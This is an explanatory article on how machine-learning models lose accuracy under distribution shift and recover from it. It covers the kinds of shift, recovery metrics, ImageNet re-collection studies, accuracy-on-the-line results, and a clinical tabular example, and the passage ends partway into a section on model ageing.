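# How learned models lose accuracy under distribution shift, and how they recover

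## What is distribution shift, and how are damage and recovery measured?

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to examples, such as e-mails marked as spam or not spam. Engineers test it on examples they held back from training, and they can expect about the same accuracy in use only if the new data come from the same distribution. *Distribution shift* means that the joint distribution of inputs and labels in use differs from the one that produced the training data. Accuracy then usually falls. Retraining, fine-tuning (further training on new data) or adaptation without labels can recover part of the loss. The measured loss and speed of recovery depend on what the model is compared with, and published measures use different comparisons.

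### Risk, source and target

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label and $\ell$ for a loss function, which puts a number on how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the true label is $y$. The *risk* of a model on a distribution $P$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\ell(f(x),y)$$

We can't compute the risk exactly because we don't have data on the whole population. Training instead lowers the empirical risk, the average loss over the training examples, which we hope is close to the true risk. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the risk is the error rate, so a filter with 95% accuracy has a risk of 0.05.

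The *source* $S$ is the distribution the model was trained on, and the *target* $T$ is the one it must now perform on. Training controls the risk of a model $f$ on the source, $R_S(f)$, but users are affected by its risk on the target, $R_T(f)$. *Excess risk* is the model's risk minus that of a stated comparator on the same distribution. The comparator is usually the best model in the class, which is the set of models the learner could have chosen (for example, all the weight settings of one neural network).

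If the two distributions can differ in any way, no guarantee about a model's accuracy is possible. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an example in which pictures of cats and dogs stay the same but their labels are swapped. A model that receives only the pictures cannot distinguish this case from no change. Researchers therefore classify shifts by what stays fixed.

### What changes, and how fast

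In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes but the rule relating inputs to labels, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. An example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still labeled "cat", but it looks unlike anything in the training set.

In *label shift*, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change but the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray, but more people have it, and the model's predictions still reflect the August base rate. If the true share rises from 0.1% to 5%, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of pneumonia for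 every image by about 53, so an X-ray that indicated a 2% probability of pneumonia in August indicates about 52% in January.

Therefore $p(y \mid x)$ generally changes under label shift too, because the base rate changes. Raschka (2024) mistakenly defines label shift with $p(y \mid x)$ held fixed in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, but the book's example of a spam filter trained on mail that is half spam, then used on mail that is only 10% spam, is sound.

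*Concept shift* is a change in the rule that links inputs to labels. Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so the right word for it depends on where the speaker lives. Reweighting old examples can't fix this, because their labels are now wrong.

In practice, covariate and label shift often occur together (*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, 2026). *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which class frequencies stay the same but the appearance of a class changes. For example, the "car" class may contain mostly sedans in training but trucks on the road.

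Accuracy alone is a poor guide to which kind of shift has occurred. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that accuracy changes with the class frequencies even when the decision rule stays the same. Suppose a filter catches 60% of spam and lets through 98% of good mail. Its accuracy is 79% when half the mail is spam and 94% when 10% is. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor the two rates separately, as recall and specificity. Lipton and colleagues prove that pure label shift changes neither rate, because the prediction depends on the label only through the input, and the distribution of inputs within each class has not changed.

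Papers do not use these terms consistently. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists two meanings of "concept shift", a changed rule and any sudden change, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) counts every change in the joint distribution as concept drift. It is safest to keep *concept shift* for a changed rule and *drift* for a shift that happens over many time steps.

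Changes also differ in timing. The benchmarking framework gives each change a start, an end and a width, which is the distance between them. An abrupt change has width zero. The standard example, used in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) among others, is COVID-19's effect on consumer behaviour. In a gradual change, old and new data arrive side by side for a while, with the share of new data growing. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) gives the example of a news reader, Kate, who wants more property news as she becomes more interested in buying a flat. Early in such a change, the few new examples are easy to mistake for noise. Some authors distinguish incremental change, in which a concept shifts in many small steps, as when a traffic camera's lens slowly wears. In recurring change, an old concept returns. For example, a shop's recommender that learned to promote Santa hats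 in December is wrong in March and right again the next winter.

### Which labels arrive, and when

How much accuracy a model can recover depends on the information it gets after the shift. In *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021) define *verification latency* as the time between the arrival of an input and the arrival of its label. An input that never gets a label has infinite latency.

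Damage and recovery are easiest to measure when labels arrive immediately or almost immediately. For example, if a model predicts tomorrow's share price, the correct answer is known by tomorrow evening.

Labels often come late, or only for some cases. A bank may wait weeks for a chargeback to confirm that a card payment was fraudulent. A lender learns whether applicants repay only for those it accepted. The model's decisions therefore determine which cases get labels, and accuracy computed on those cases alone can be biased.

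In a third setting, only unlabelled inputs are available. *Test-time adaptation* updates a deployed model on the same inputs it has to predict. It minimises a *proxy loss*, a quantity that can be computed without labels, such as the entropy of the predictions, which is low when the model is confident. Domain adaptation, an older technique, also uses unlabelled target inputs, but it trains the model on them together with labelled source data before deployment and then freezes it, as Maharana and colleagues explain.

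In some cases the model gets no data from the target, as in domain generalisation. Engineers train the model on several sources, hoping to cover the target, and don't adapt it afterwards.

Unlabelled inputs can reveal that $p(x)$ has changed, but not that cats and dogs have been swapped. Without labels, the operator also cannot confirm that an adapting model is improving, a difficulty Gomes and colleagues raise for streams that have labels only at the start. Experimenters could plot the published recovery curves for label-free methods because they had labels that they withheld from the model.

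### Jump, stretch and floor

Let $f_0$ be the model at the moment of the shift, $f_t$ the model $t$ steps later, $f_\infty$ the model on which adaptation settles, and $f^*$ the comparator. The excess risk at step $t$ splits in two:

$$R_T(f_t) - R_T(f^*) = \big(R_T(f_t) - R_T(f_\infty)\big) + \big(R_T(f_\infty) - R_T(f^*)\big)$$

At $t=0$, the left side is the first jump. The first bracket on the right shrinks as the model adapts. The second is the floor, which remains no matter how long one waits. Summing the left side over all steps gives the expected number of extra mistakes caused by the shift.

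A hypothetical spam filter is 95% accurate until spammers change their habits overnight, which lowers its accuracy to 80%. The best filter of its class would reach 94% on the new mail. The filter learns from users' corrections, and after 400 messages its accuracy is 89.3%, which is 95% of the best attainable level. Its excess error, the gap between its error rate and the best filter's, starts at 14 percentage points. If it falls in a straight line to 4.7, it averages 9.35 points, which amounts to about 37 extra mistakes over the 400 messages. The filter makes about 61 mistakes in total, and the best filter would have made 24.

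If learning stops at 89.3%, the floor is 4.7 points, or 47 extra mistakes per thousand messages. After about 800 more messages, these extra mistakes outnumber those made during the whole recovery. A fast recovery to a mediocre level can therefore easily lead to more mistakes overall than a slower, more complete one.

The measured result depends on what the filter is compared with, even though its behavior is the same. The filter has made 41 more mistakes than it would have at its former accuracy of 95%. One percentage point of that accuracy gap can never close, because the new mail is harder for every filter in the class. But the filter has made about 19 fewer mistakes than the old filter would have if left alone at 80%.

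When labels are missing, a third comparator matters, which is the best accuracy a filter could reach without them. Suppose this is 90%. Against this comparator, the extra mistakes drop to 21, and the filter passes 95% of the attainable level (85.5%) after about 237 messages instead of 400. Against the old accuracy of 95%, the same rule gives a threshold of 90.25%, which the filter has not reached by message 400.

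Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of label-free comparator in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*. They take the model that minimises the proxy loss within a fixed distance of the starting weights, then measure its true loss. Because a proxy loss and the true loss generally disagree, they argue that label-free methods should not be judged against the best model in the class. This comparison is fair to the method but of little use to the user, because excess risk can be zero while the error rate is high. Excess risk can even be negative, since the minimiser of the proxy loss need not be the most accurate model in its neighbourhood, and the starting model itself may be better. Studies of ongoing drift use another measure, dynamic regret, which is total loss over time minus that of a comparator that can change at every step.

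### Recovery analysis

On a real data stream, we usually don't know when the distribution changed or how good the learner could have become afterwards. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2015), in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, avoid both problems by constructing the shift themselves from real data.

They start from two streams, A and B, with the same kinds of inputs and outputs. One of their suggestions is quality ratings of red wine for A and of white wine for B. Shuffling each stream at random makes it stationary. A third stream, C, draws its example at time $t$ from A with probability $\lambda(t)$ and otherwise from B, where

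$$\lambda(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(4(t - t_0)/w\right)}$$

This is a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, which here falls from 1 to 0. At the midpoint $t_0$, half the examples come from each stream. The share of A drops from about 88% to 12% over the $w$ steps centered on the midpoint, so a larger $w$ makes the change more gradual.

The same learning algorithm then runs on all three streams. Its curve on B is the missing baseline, since it shows how well the algorithm performs when it has never learned anything else. Recovery is complete if the curve on C climbs to the level of the curve on B.

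Two numbers summarise these curves. *Duration* is $(t_2 - t_1)/T$, where $t_1$ is when accuracy on C drops below 95% of the curve for A, $t_2$ is when it returns to 95% of the curve for B, and $T$ is the length of the stream. *Maximum performance loss* is the largest relative shortfall of C below the lower of the two pure curves at each moment. For the invented spam filter, with pure levels of 95% and 94% and a low of 80% on C, the loss is $(94-80)/94$, or about 15%. Its duration is 0.04 if the stream holds 10,000 messages and 0.2 if it holds 2,000, so durations from streams of different lengths are not directly comparable.

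Shaker and Hüllermeier also ask how much accuracy any learner should be expected to lose in the middle of a change. A model fitted to A keeps its usual accuracy on the A-share of the mixture and, at worst, gets everything else wrong. The same reasoning applies to a model fitted to B. The higher of these two worst-case accuracies is a lower bound on the accuracy of the best model in the class. This bound is loose, since with usual accuracies of 95% and 94% it is only 47.5% at the midpoint.

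Their experiments show why stream length matters. In one, the task in A is to predict whether a mushroom is edible, and B contains the same 8,124 mushrooms with the labels inverted, which is a pure concept shift. The accuracy of a learner based on decision trees fell drastically, then recovered almost to the best curve. With the same inversion on 683 breast-cancer cases, the tree learners never recovered, apparently because the data ran out before they could rebuild their trees. A learner that stores examples and deletes stale ones did recover, after its accuracy dipped below even the loose minimum.

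A drawback of this baseline is that it compares each algorithm only with itself, so one that never exceeds 60% on B counts as recovered at 57%. Shuffling also removes any order in the original data, including the runs of similar cases that a deployed model would encounter.

### A single score for the whole curve

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) deals with systems that learn by acting and receiving rewards, but its measures apply to any performance curve. The paper rescales performance to run from 0 to 1 and fixes a window of $H$ steps after the shift.

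*Recovery time* $T_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of steps from the shift until performance, having passed its lowest point, first reaches a preset target. It is zero if no recovery was necessary and $H$ if the target stays out of reach. *Recovery gain* $\Delta_{\text{rec}}$ is performance at the end of the window, $Z_{\text{end}}$, minus the lowest value in it. The *shift adaptation score* joins them:

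$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \frac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H}\,(1-\Delta_{\text{rec}})(1-Z_{\text{end}})}$$

Here $Z_{\text{final}}$ is a weighted average of two means, $Z_{\text{post}}$ for performance after the shift and $Z_{\text{pre}}$ for performance before it. The earlier mean counts for more the further the later one falls short of a perfect 1. With $g$ for that shortfall, $1 - Z_{\text{post}}$, the average is

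$$Z_{\text{final}} = \frac{Z_{\text{post}} + g\,Z_{\text{pre}}}{1+g}$$

The score's numerator rises with average and final accuracy, and its denominator is larger when recovery is slower. The score lies between 0 and 1. The scores below are for four possible recovery paths of the invented spam filter, with a window of 400 messages and a target accuracy of 89.3%.

| Accuracy over the 400 messages | Extra mistakes | Recovery time | Score |
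|---|---|---|---|
| Leaps to 89% after the first message, then creeps to 89.3% | 19 | 400 | 0.82 |
| Climbs in a straight line from 80% to 89.3% | 37 | 400 | 0.80 |
| Stays at 80% and reaches 89.3% only at the last message | 56 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Stays at 80% throughout | 56 | 400 (target not reached) | 0.68 |

The first three filters have the same recovery time, and their scores differ by 0.04, yet the third makes almost three times as many extra mistakes as the first. The third and fourth make the same number of extra mistakes within the window, but their scores differ by 0.1 because the score weights the final message so heavily. That weighting may be reasonable if the last reading predicts later performance, but it is risky if that reading is noisy.

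The formula does not include the immediate drop at the shift, which Wibowo and colleagues report separately. Slow recovery is not penalized if performance ends at a perfect 1, because the penalty is multiplied by $1-Z_{\text{end}}$. If two filters have identical accuracy after the shift, the one that was better before it, and so fell further, scores higher. A deeper dip with the same average and final performance also raises the score, because it increases the recovery gain.

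Recovery time measures only how long performance takes to first reach the target, so a model can count as recovered even if its performance drops again right afterwards. Zhou and colleagues address this in their formal version, recovery complexity, which requires excess risk to stay below the chosen level with high probability at every later step.

Wibowo and colleagues advise reporting the components alongside the score, because learners that behave differently can score nearly the same. In their experiments, two learners scored 0.736 and 0.733, but one never fell below 0.76 and ended at 0.78, while the other fell to 0.54 and ended at 0.90.

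## How much accuracy do models lose on data from a new source?

The loss at the moment of a shift is simplest to measure with a frozen model. Researchers compare the model's accuracy on held-out source data with its accuracy on labelled data from another place, population or team of collectors. The largest studies of this kind use photographs.

### Collecting ImageNet again

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that was the standard test of image classifiers for about a decade. CIFAR-10 is a smaller collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. By 2019, researchers had tuned so many models against the same test images that some of the reported progress might not have been real. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for both collections. They drew candidates from the original sources (the photo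 site Flickr, in ImageNet's case), followed the original labelling instructions, and collected 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

Every model did worse on the new test sets. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance can't explain this drop, because the 95% confidence interval for a test set of 10,000 images extends at most about one point either way.

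If the cause were overfitting to the old test images, the newest models should have gained little on the new ones, since they had the most tuning behind them. In fact their gains grew. The fitted lines, in percentages, were

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

Both slopes exceed 1, so each point of accuracy gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. The ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

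The difficulty of the new test images depended on how often crowd workers had agreed with their labels. Workers had looked at each candidate image and voted on whether it showed the class in question. The share who said yes is the image's *selection frequency*. Recht and colleagues made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, all correctly labelled. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that matched the original's selection frequencies, fell by 3.2 on images with a frequency of at least 0.7, and rose by 2.1 on the images that workers selected most often. This 14-point spread is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and models built to match it.

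*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that even the matched set was poorly matched. The paper compares the problem to tossing fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but about half will land tails on the next toss. Similarly, a doubtful Flickr photo could enter the new test set because a few workers happened to select it. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained.

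Roughly 70% of the field's best-known accuracy drop came from how the images were picked. The models still got those images wrong, though, and other work has found that people classify the old and new images about equally well.

### Effective robustness

The size of a drop is a poor measure of robustness, because more accurate models tend to lose less. Accuracy after the shift is no better, because it mostly reflects how good the model was to begin with. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore ask whether a model does better on shifted data than its ordinary test accuracy would predict. They fit a curve $\beta$ to 78 standard models, which gives the expected target accuracy for each level of source accuracy. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is its height above that curve:

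$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_T(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_S(f))$$

With the ImageNet line above as the baseline, a model that scores 80% on the old images should score 68.6% on the new ones. If it scores 71% instead, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

A technique can raise effective robustness and still make a model worse, by lowering its source accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, which is target accuracy with the technique minus target accuracy without it. One technique trains models to withstand adversarial examples, which are images with tiny pixel changes computed to fool a classifier. On a test of near-identical video frames, such models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but for one common architecture the average relative robustness was −8.5 points, meaning that the training lowered target accuracy.

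The full study tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts with unaltered images. Source accuracy predicted target accuracy well on newly collected datasets. Among standard models, it explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on the re-collected ImageNet and 95% on ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed in varied scenes. Most robustness techniques left target accuracy close to what source accuracy predicted. Resistance to artificial damage such as noise and blur hardly carried over to the re-collected ImageNet. Effective robustness, the accuracy a model has beyond that prediction, had a correlation of only 0.24 between corrupted images and the re-collected ImageNet. Training on far more data was the main exception, but it helped only slightly on the re-collected ImageNet, where one of the strongest models lost 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6.

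Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found a similar result for domain generalisation in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Across seven datasets, carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the specialised algorithms.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern beyond ImageNet, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plot each model as a point, with source accuracy on the horizontal axis and target accuracy on the vertical axis. They rescale both axes with the *probit* transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. This stretches out the top of the range, where each further percentage point is harder to gain.

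The CIFAR-10 results above show why the probit scale helps. A model with 85.6% accuracy on the old images lost 12.5 points on the new ones, and a model with 98.4% lost only 2.9 points, but both fell by 0.45 on the probit scale.

Recht and colleagues have a simple explanation for this kind of regularity. Suppose each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each model has a skill $s$. If the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(\text{skill} - \text{difficulty})$, the model's accuracy is

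$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, $\mu$ rises, $\sigma$ stays the same, and every model drops by the same distance on the probit scale. A change in $\sigma$ also changes the slope.

The quality of the fit is usually given as $R^2$, the share of the variation in (rescaled) target accuracy that the line accounts for. A value near 1 means that the loss is predictable, and it can still be large. The diagonal marks equal accuracy on both datasets, so the loss is the distance below it. Miller and colleagues report these fits, among others:

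| Task | What differs in the target data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Re-collected images | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Re-collected images | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animal photos (iWildCam), pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animal photos (iWildCam), models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

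On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of source data moved it along the line without taking it off.

Miller and colleagues also prove that a line must appear in one idealised case. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and it moves the centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier that does not depend on that direction,

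$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_T) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S)$$

with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. The random movement hardly matters because, in high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a source accuracy of 97.7% becomes 92% and one of 84% becomes 76%. The proof fails if the classifier has some information about where the data will move, which pretraining can supply.

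Fitting the line requires target labels to score several models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate the line without labels, from how often two models give the same answer. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow a similar one.

### When better models do worse

The linear trend between accuracy on the original source and accuracy on a new one does not always hold. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images from several hospitals, used to test tumour detection. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at a new hospital.

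Some of that scatter hides a downward slope. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Lin and colleagues retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks for this task, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network's results, longer training raised source accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. When they pooled the networks and kept only the longest training runs, the results formed a vertical band instead of a slope. They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern by pooling models in this way. They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. In such cases, choosing a model by source accuracy alone will miss the one that performs best on the new data.

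The usual explanation for the loss is that the model relies on a *spurious feature*, a pattern that predicts the label in the source data but misleads in the target data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that uses the ground to tell them apart gains accuracy on photos like these but loses it on photos of cows on a beach.

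Wrong labels can make matters worse, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show. A large network can memorise mislabelled examples, and to do so it may put weight on details that have nothing to do with the class. This costs little until a shift moves those details. For a linear classifier, they prove that the shift turns a correct positive prediction into an error with probability at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, where

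$$\Gamma = \frac{n\,(\tau\gamma - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of irrelevant features that the classifier uses, and $\tau$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest weights on them. $\gamma$ measures how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, $\sigma$ is the spread of the shift, and $C$ is the classifier's largest margin on a positive example. The bound requires $C \le n\tau\gamma$. When $n$ is large, $\Gamma$ grows in proportion to $n$. More data may not help, because a bigger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the paper's simulations, adding data raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy.

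They then trained more than 400 models on satellite images, with a built-in link between region and label and a label noise rate of 0.5. Among models that fitted every training label, those with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the model memorised the noise. The experiment shows that the correlation can turn negative on realistic images, but because the noise rate was so high, it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

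Popular benchmarks rarely show reversals. One possible explanation is that spurious features seldom do much harm in practice. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the benchmarks are at fault. They derive conditions under which a target dataset can reveal that a model relies on spurious features. Under those conditions, accuracy on the source and target data should not have a strong positive correlation. Most of the leading benchmarks do have one, so they are a poor test of methods designed to remove spurious features. This could also be why ordinary training did so well in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison. The conference version recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build better tests. A dataset that is unsuitable for testing these methods may still represent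 a shift that users face.

A strong correlation between source and target accuracy over a whole test set can also hide a negative correlation on most of its images. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,800 chest X-ray classifiers trained on four collections and tested on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the classifiers, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86. An algorithm then searched for a large subset of images with the lowest possible correlation, and found 55,000 on which it was −0.60. Accuracy on the other 16,433 images must vary enough between models to outweigh the negative correlation on the rest.

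Because a search for negative correlations might find one by luck, the researchers tested the chosen subset on models that had played no part in the search. They also found that random subsets kept the positive correlation. The size of the effect varied a great deal. In PACS, a set of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clear reversal held only 6% of the images. The −0.60 is not a forecast for any real clinic, because an algorithm selected the patients to produce a negative correlation. It is more worrying that the subset had some medical meaning. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) and on patients with an enlarged central chest.

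### What pretraining changed

Pretraining, which means training a model first on a large, general dataset, sometimes lifts the model above the line. In the study by Taori and colleagues, two networks used Google's collection of 300 million images, but one had an effective robustness of 1.1 points and the other −0.23, so having many images is not enough. The gain also depends on the test data. Extra data gave up to 29.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

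Miller and colleagues also found that the effect of pretraining varied between datasets. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the ordinary line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images, though further up it, but followed a different line for the animal photos. They conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet makes networks better at handling varied camera angles, which helps with a new wildlife camera but is of little use for satellite images, all taken from above. When they applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, the results lay closer to the diagonal, so some of the usual loss comes from training on the source data.

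CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text from the web. Without fine-tuning, it scored much higher on several ImageNet variants than other models with the same source accuracy. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 study in which Fang and colleagues credit the diversity of CLIP's training data. Another explanation is that the test data were not new to CLIP, because sketches and sculptures like those in the variants are common on the web.

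Li and colleagues' results fit the second explanation better. On new tasks with a kind of shift that was rare in CLIP's pretraining data, CLIP lost disproportionately more accuracy than models trained from scratch, even when the shift was mild. Further training on that kind of shift made CLIP considerably more robust in general. The two explanations overlap, because varied data are also more likely to contain something that resembles the target. One could separate them by deleting every image that resembles the target from a varied training set, retraining the model and measuring how much robustness remains. The difference matters to users when a model is given data unlike anything on the web, such as the output of a new hospital scanner.

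### Tables and clinical records

Banks, insurers and hospitals mostly keep their data in tables. A photo of a cat usually contains everything needed to label it, but a row in a table may leave out much of what determines the outcome. This makes concept shift a more obvious danger. Let $r_S(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ when labels follow the source rule, and $r_T(x)$ its expected loss when they follow the target rule. The change in risk then splits exactly into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different rule:

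$$R_T(f)-R_S(f) = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\,r_S(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\,r_S(x)\Big) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big(r_T(x)-r_S(x)\big)$$

Suppose a loan model errs on 5% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. If 10% of applicants are self-employed, its error rate is 6.5%. In a new region where half are self-employed, the rate rises to 12.5% even if nothing else changes. If the model also errs on 30% of the self-employed there, because their businesses fail for different reasons, the rate is 17.5%. Of the 11 percentage points lost, 6 come from covariate shift and 5 from concept shift. Reweighting the old data might recover some of the 6, but recovering the other 5 requires new labels. The split also depends on which variables the data includes. If the self-employed in the new region are mostly farmers and the data recorded occupation, some of the apparent concept shift would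 be covariate shift.

*Data Curation Matters* (2025) applies the accuracy-on-the-line test to tabular data, using many model configurations trained on one source. Because shifts often come with class imbalance, which can make accuracy badly misleading, the paper also plots macro F1, a score that gives every class equal weight. For example, if one borrower in ten defaults, a model that predicts "will repay" for everyone is 90% accurate but identifies no defaulters.

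*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies* of a model that flags high-risk pregnancies from tabular data such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose. Researchers tested the model, which was developed using Asian benchmark data, on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria.

| Measure | Internal test | Nigerian records |
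|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 0.957 | 0.745 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |

AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random high-risk patient above a random low-risk one, so guessing scores 0.5. Sensitivity is the share of high-risk patients the model identifies. At the same specificity, the model would miss about 4 in 100 high-risk patients in the internal test and about 25 in 100 in Nigeria. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted risk and observed frequency.

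A different share of high-risk patients can't by itself explain the fall in AUROC, because pure label shift doesn't affect how well the model ranks one class above the other. Either the patients or their measurements differed within each class, or the hospitals judged risk by a different standard. The calibration error is less informative, since a change in the share of high-risk patients could raise it on its own.

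The choice of training data affected performance about as much as the move to Nigerian records did. Models trained on one public collection reached an AUROC of 0.920 on the Nigerian records, and models trained on another reached 0.816. Logistic regression, a much simpler method than the ensembles, lost less performance across borders.

The worst result was for the third of patients with the highest blood glucose, where AUROC was 0.581 and the false-positive rate was 0.667. Yesil takes this to mean that the model misclassifies two-thirds of diabetic pregnant women as high-risk, but the false-positive rate covers only women who were not high-risk, and high glucose in a data table is not a diagnosis of diabetes. The group contains only about 127 of the 382 records, and the confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.430 to 0.732, so there is too little data to tell whether the model is useless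 for these patients or merely poor.

### Why deployed systems may lose more, or less

People build shifted test sets to show a loss in accuracy, and how they build them affects the size of that loss. ImageNet-A contains only photos that one network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than that network scored close to chance on these photos, while stronger models gained at least 8 points of accuracy on them for every point they gained on ImageNet. The initial loss on ImageNet-A therefore mostly reflects the mistakes of that one ResNet-50.

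Most benchmarks also test only one severity of each shift. Li and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits in ten steps and trained small networks on clean and barely noisy images. With ordinary training, the networks that did best at the fourth step averaged 77.8% accuracy there, 47.7% at the fifth and 26.5% at the sixth. They would have looked fairly robust on a benchmark that stopped at the fourth step. Larger networks kept more of their accuracy, but they also lost a great deal by the sixth step.

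The size of the accuracy loss also depends on the model, and much of the evidence above comes from image classifiers built before 2021. The re-collected ImageNet has been public since 2019, so newer models may have been trained on its images, which would make their accuracy losses look smaller than they are. Salaudeen, quoted by Stanford HAI, warns against assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

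A deployed model may lose less accuracy than a frozen one, because its operators can recalibrate it, choose better training data or fine-tune it on local cases. But it may do worse than studies suggest, because researchers often clean their records first, while a clinic has to work with missing values and mistyped blood pressures. Data also keep changing after launch, so the results of a test on the first day can go out of date.

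A local test is the best guide, and it doesn't have to be large. If a hospital labels 400 of its own cases, chosen at random, and the model is right on 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points. That is much smaller than the 14-point accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest versions of the re-collected ImageNet.

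## How fast do deployed models go out of date?

A model that nobody updates stays the same while its data change. Its accuracy can then fall for two reasons, and only one of them is the model's age. Let $f_s$ be a model trained on data from time $s$, $f_t$ a model trained the same way on data from a later time $t$, and $R_t$ the risk on data from time $t$. The change in the old model's risk splits exactly:

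$$R_t(f_s) - R_s(f_s) = \big(R_t(f_s) - R_t(f_t)\big) + \big(R_t(f_t) - R_s(f_s)\big)$$

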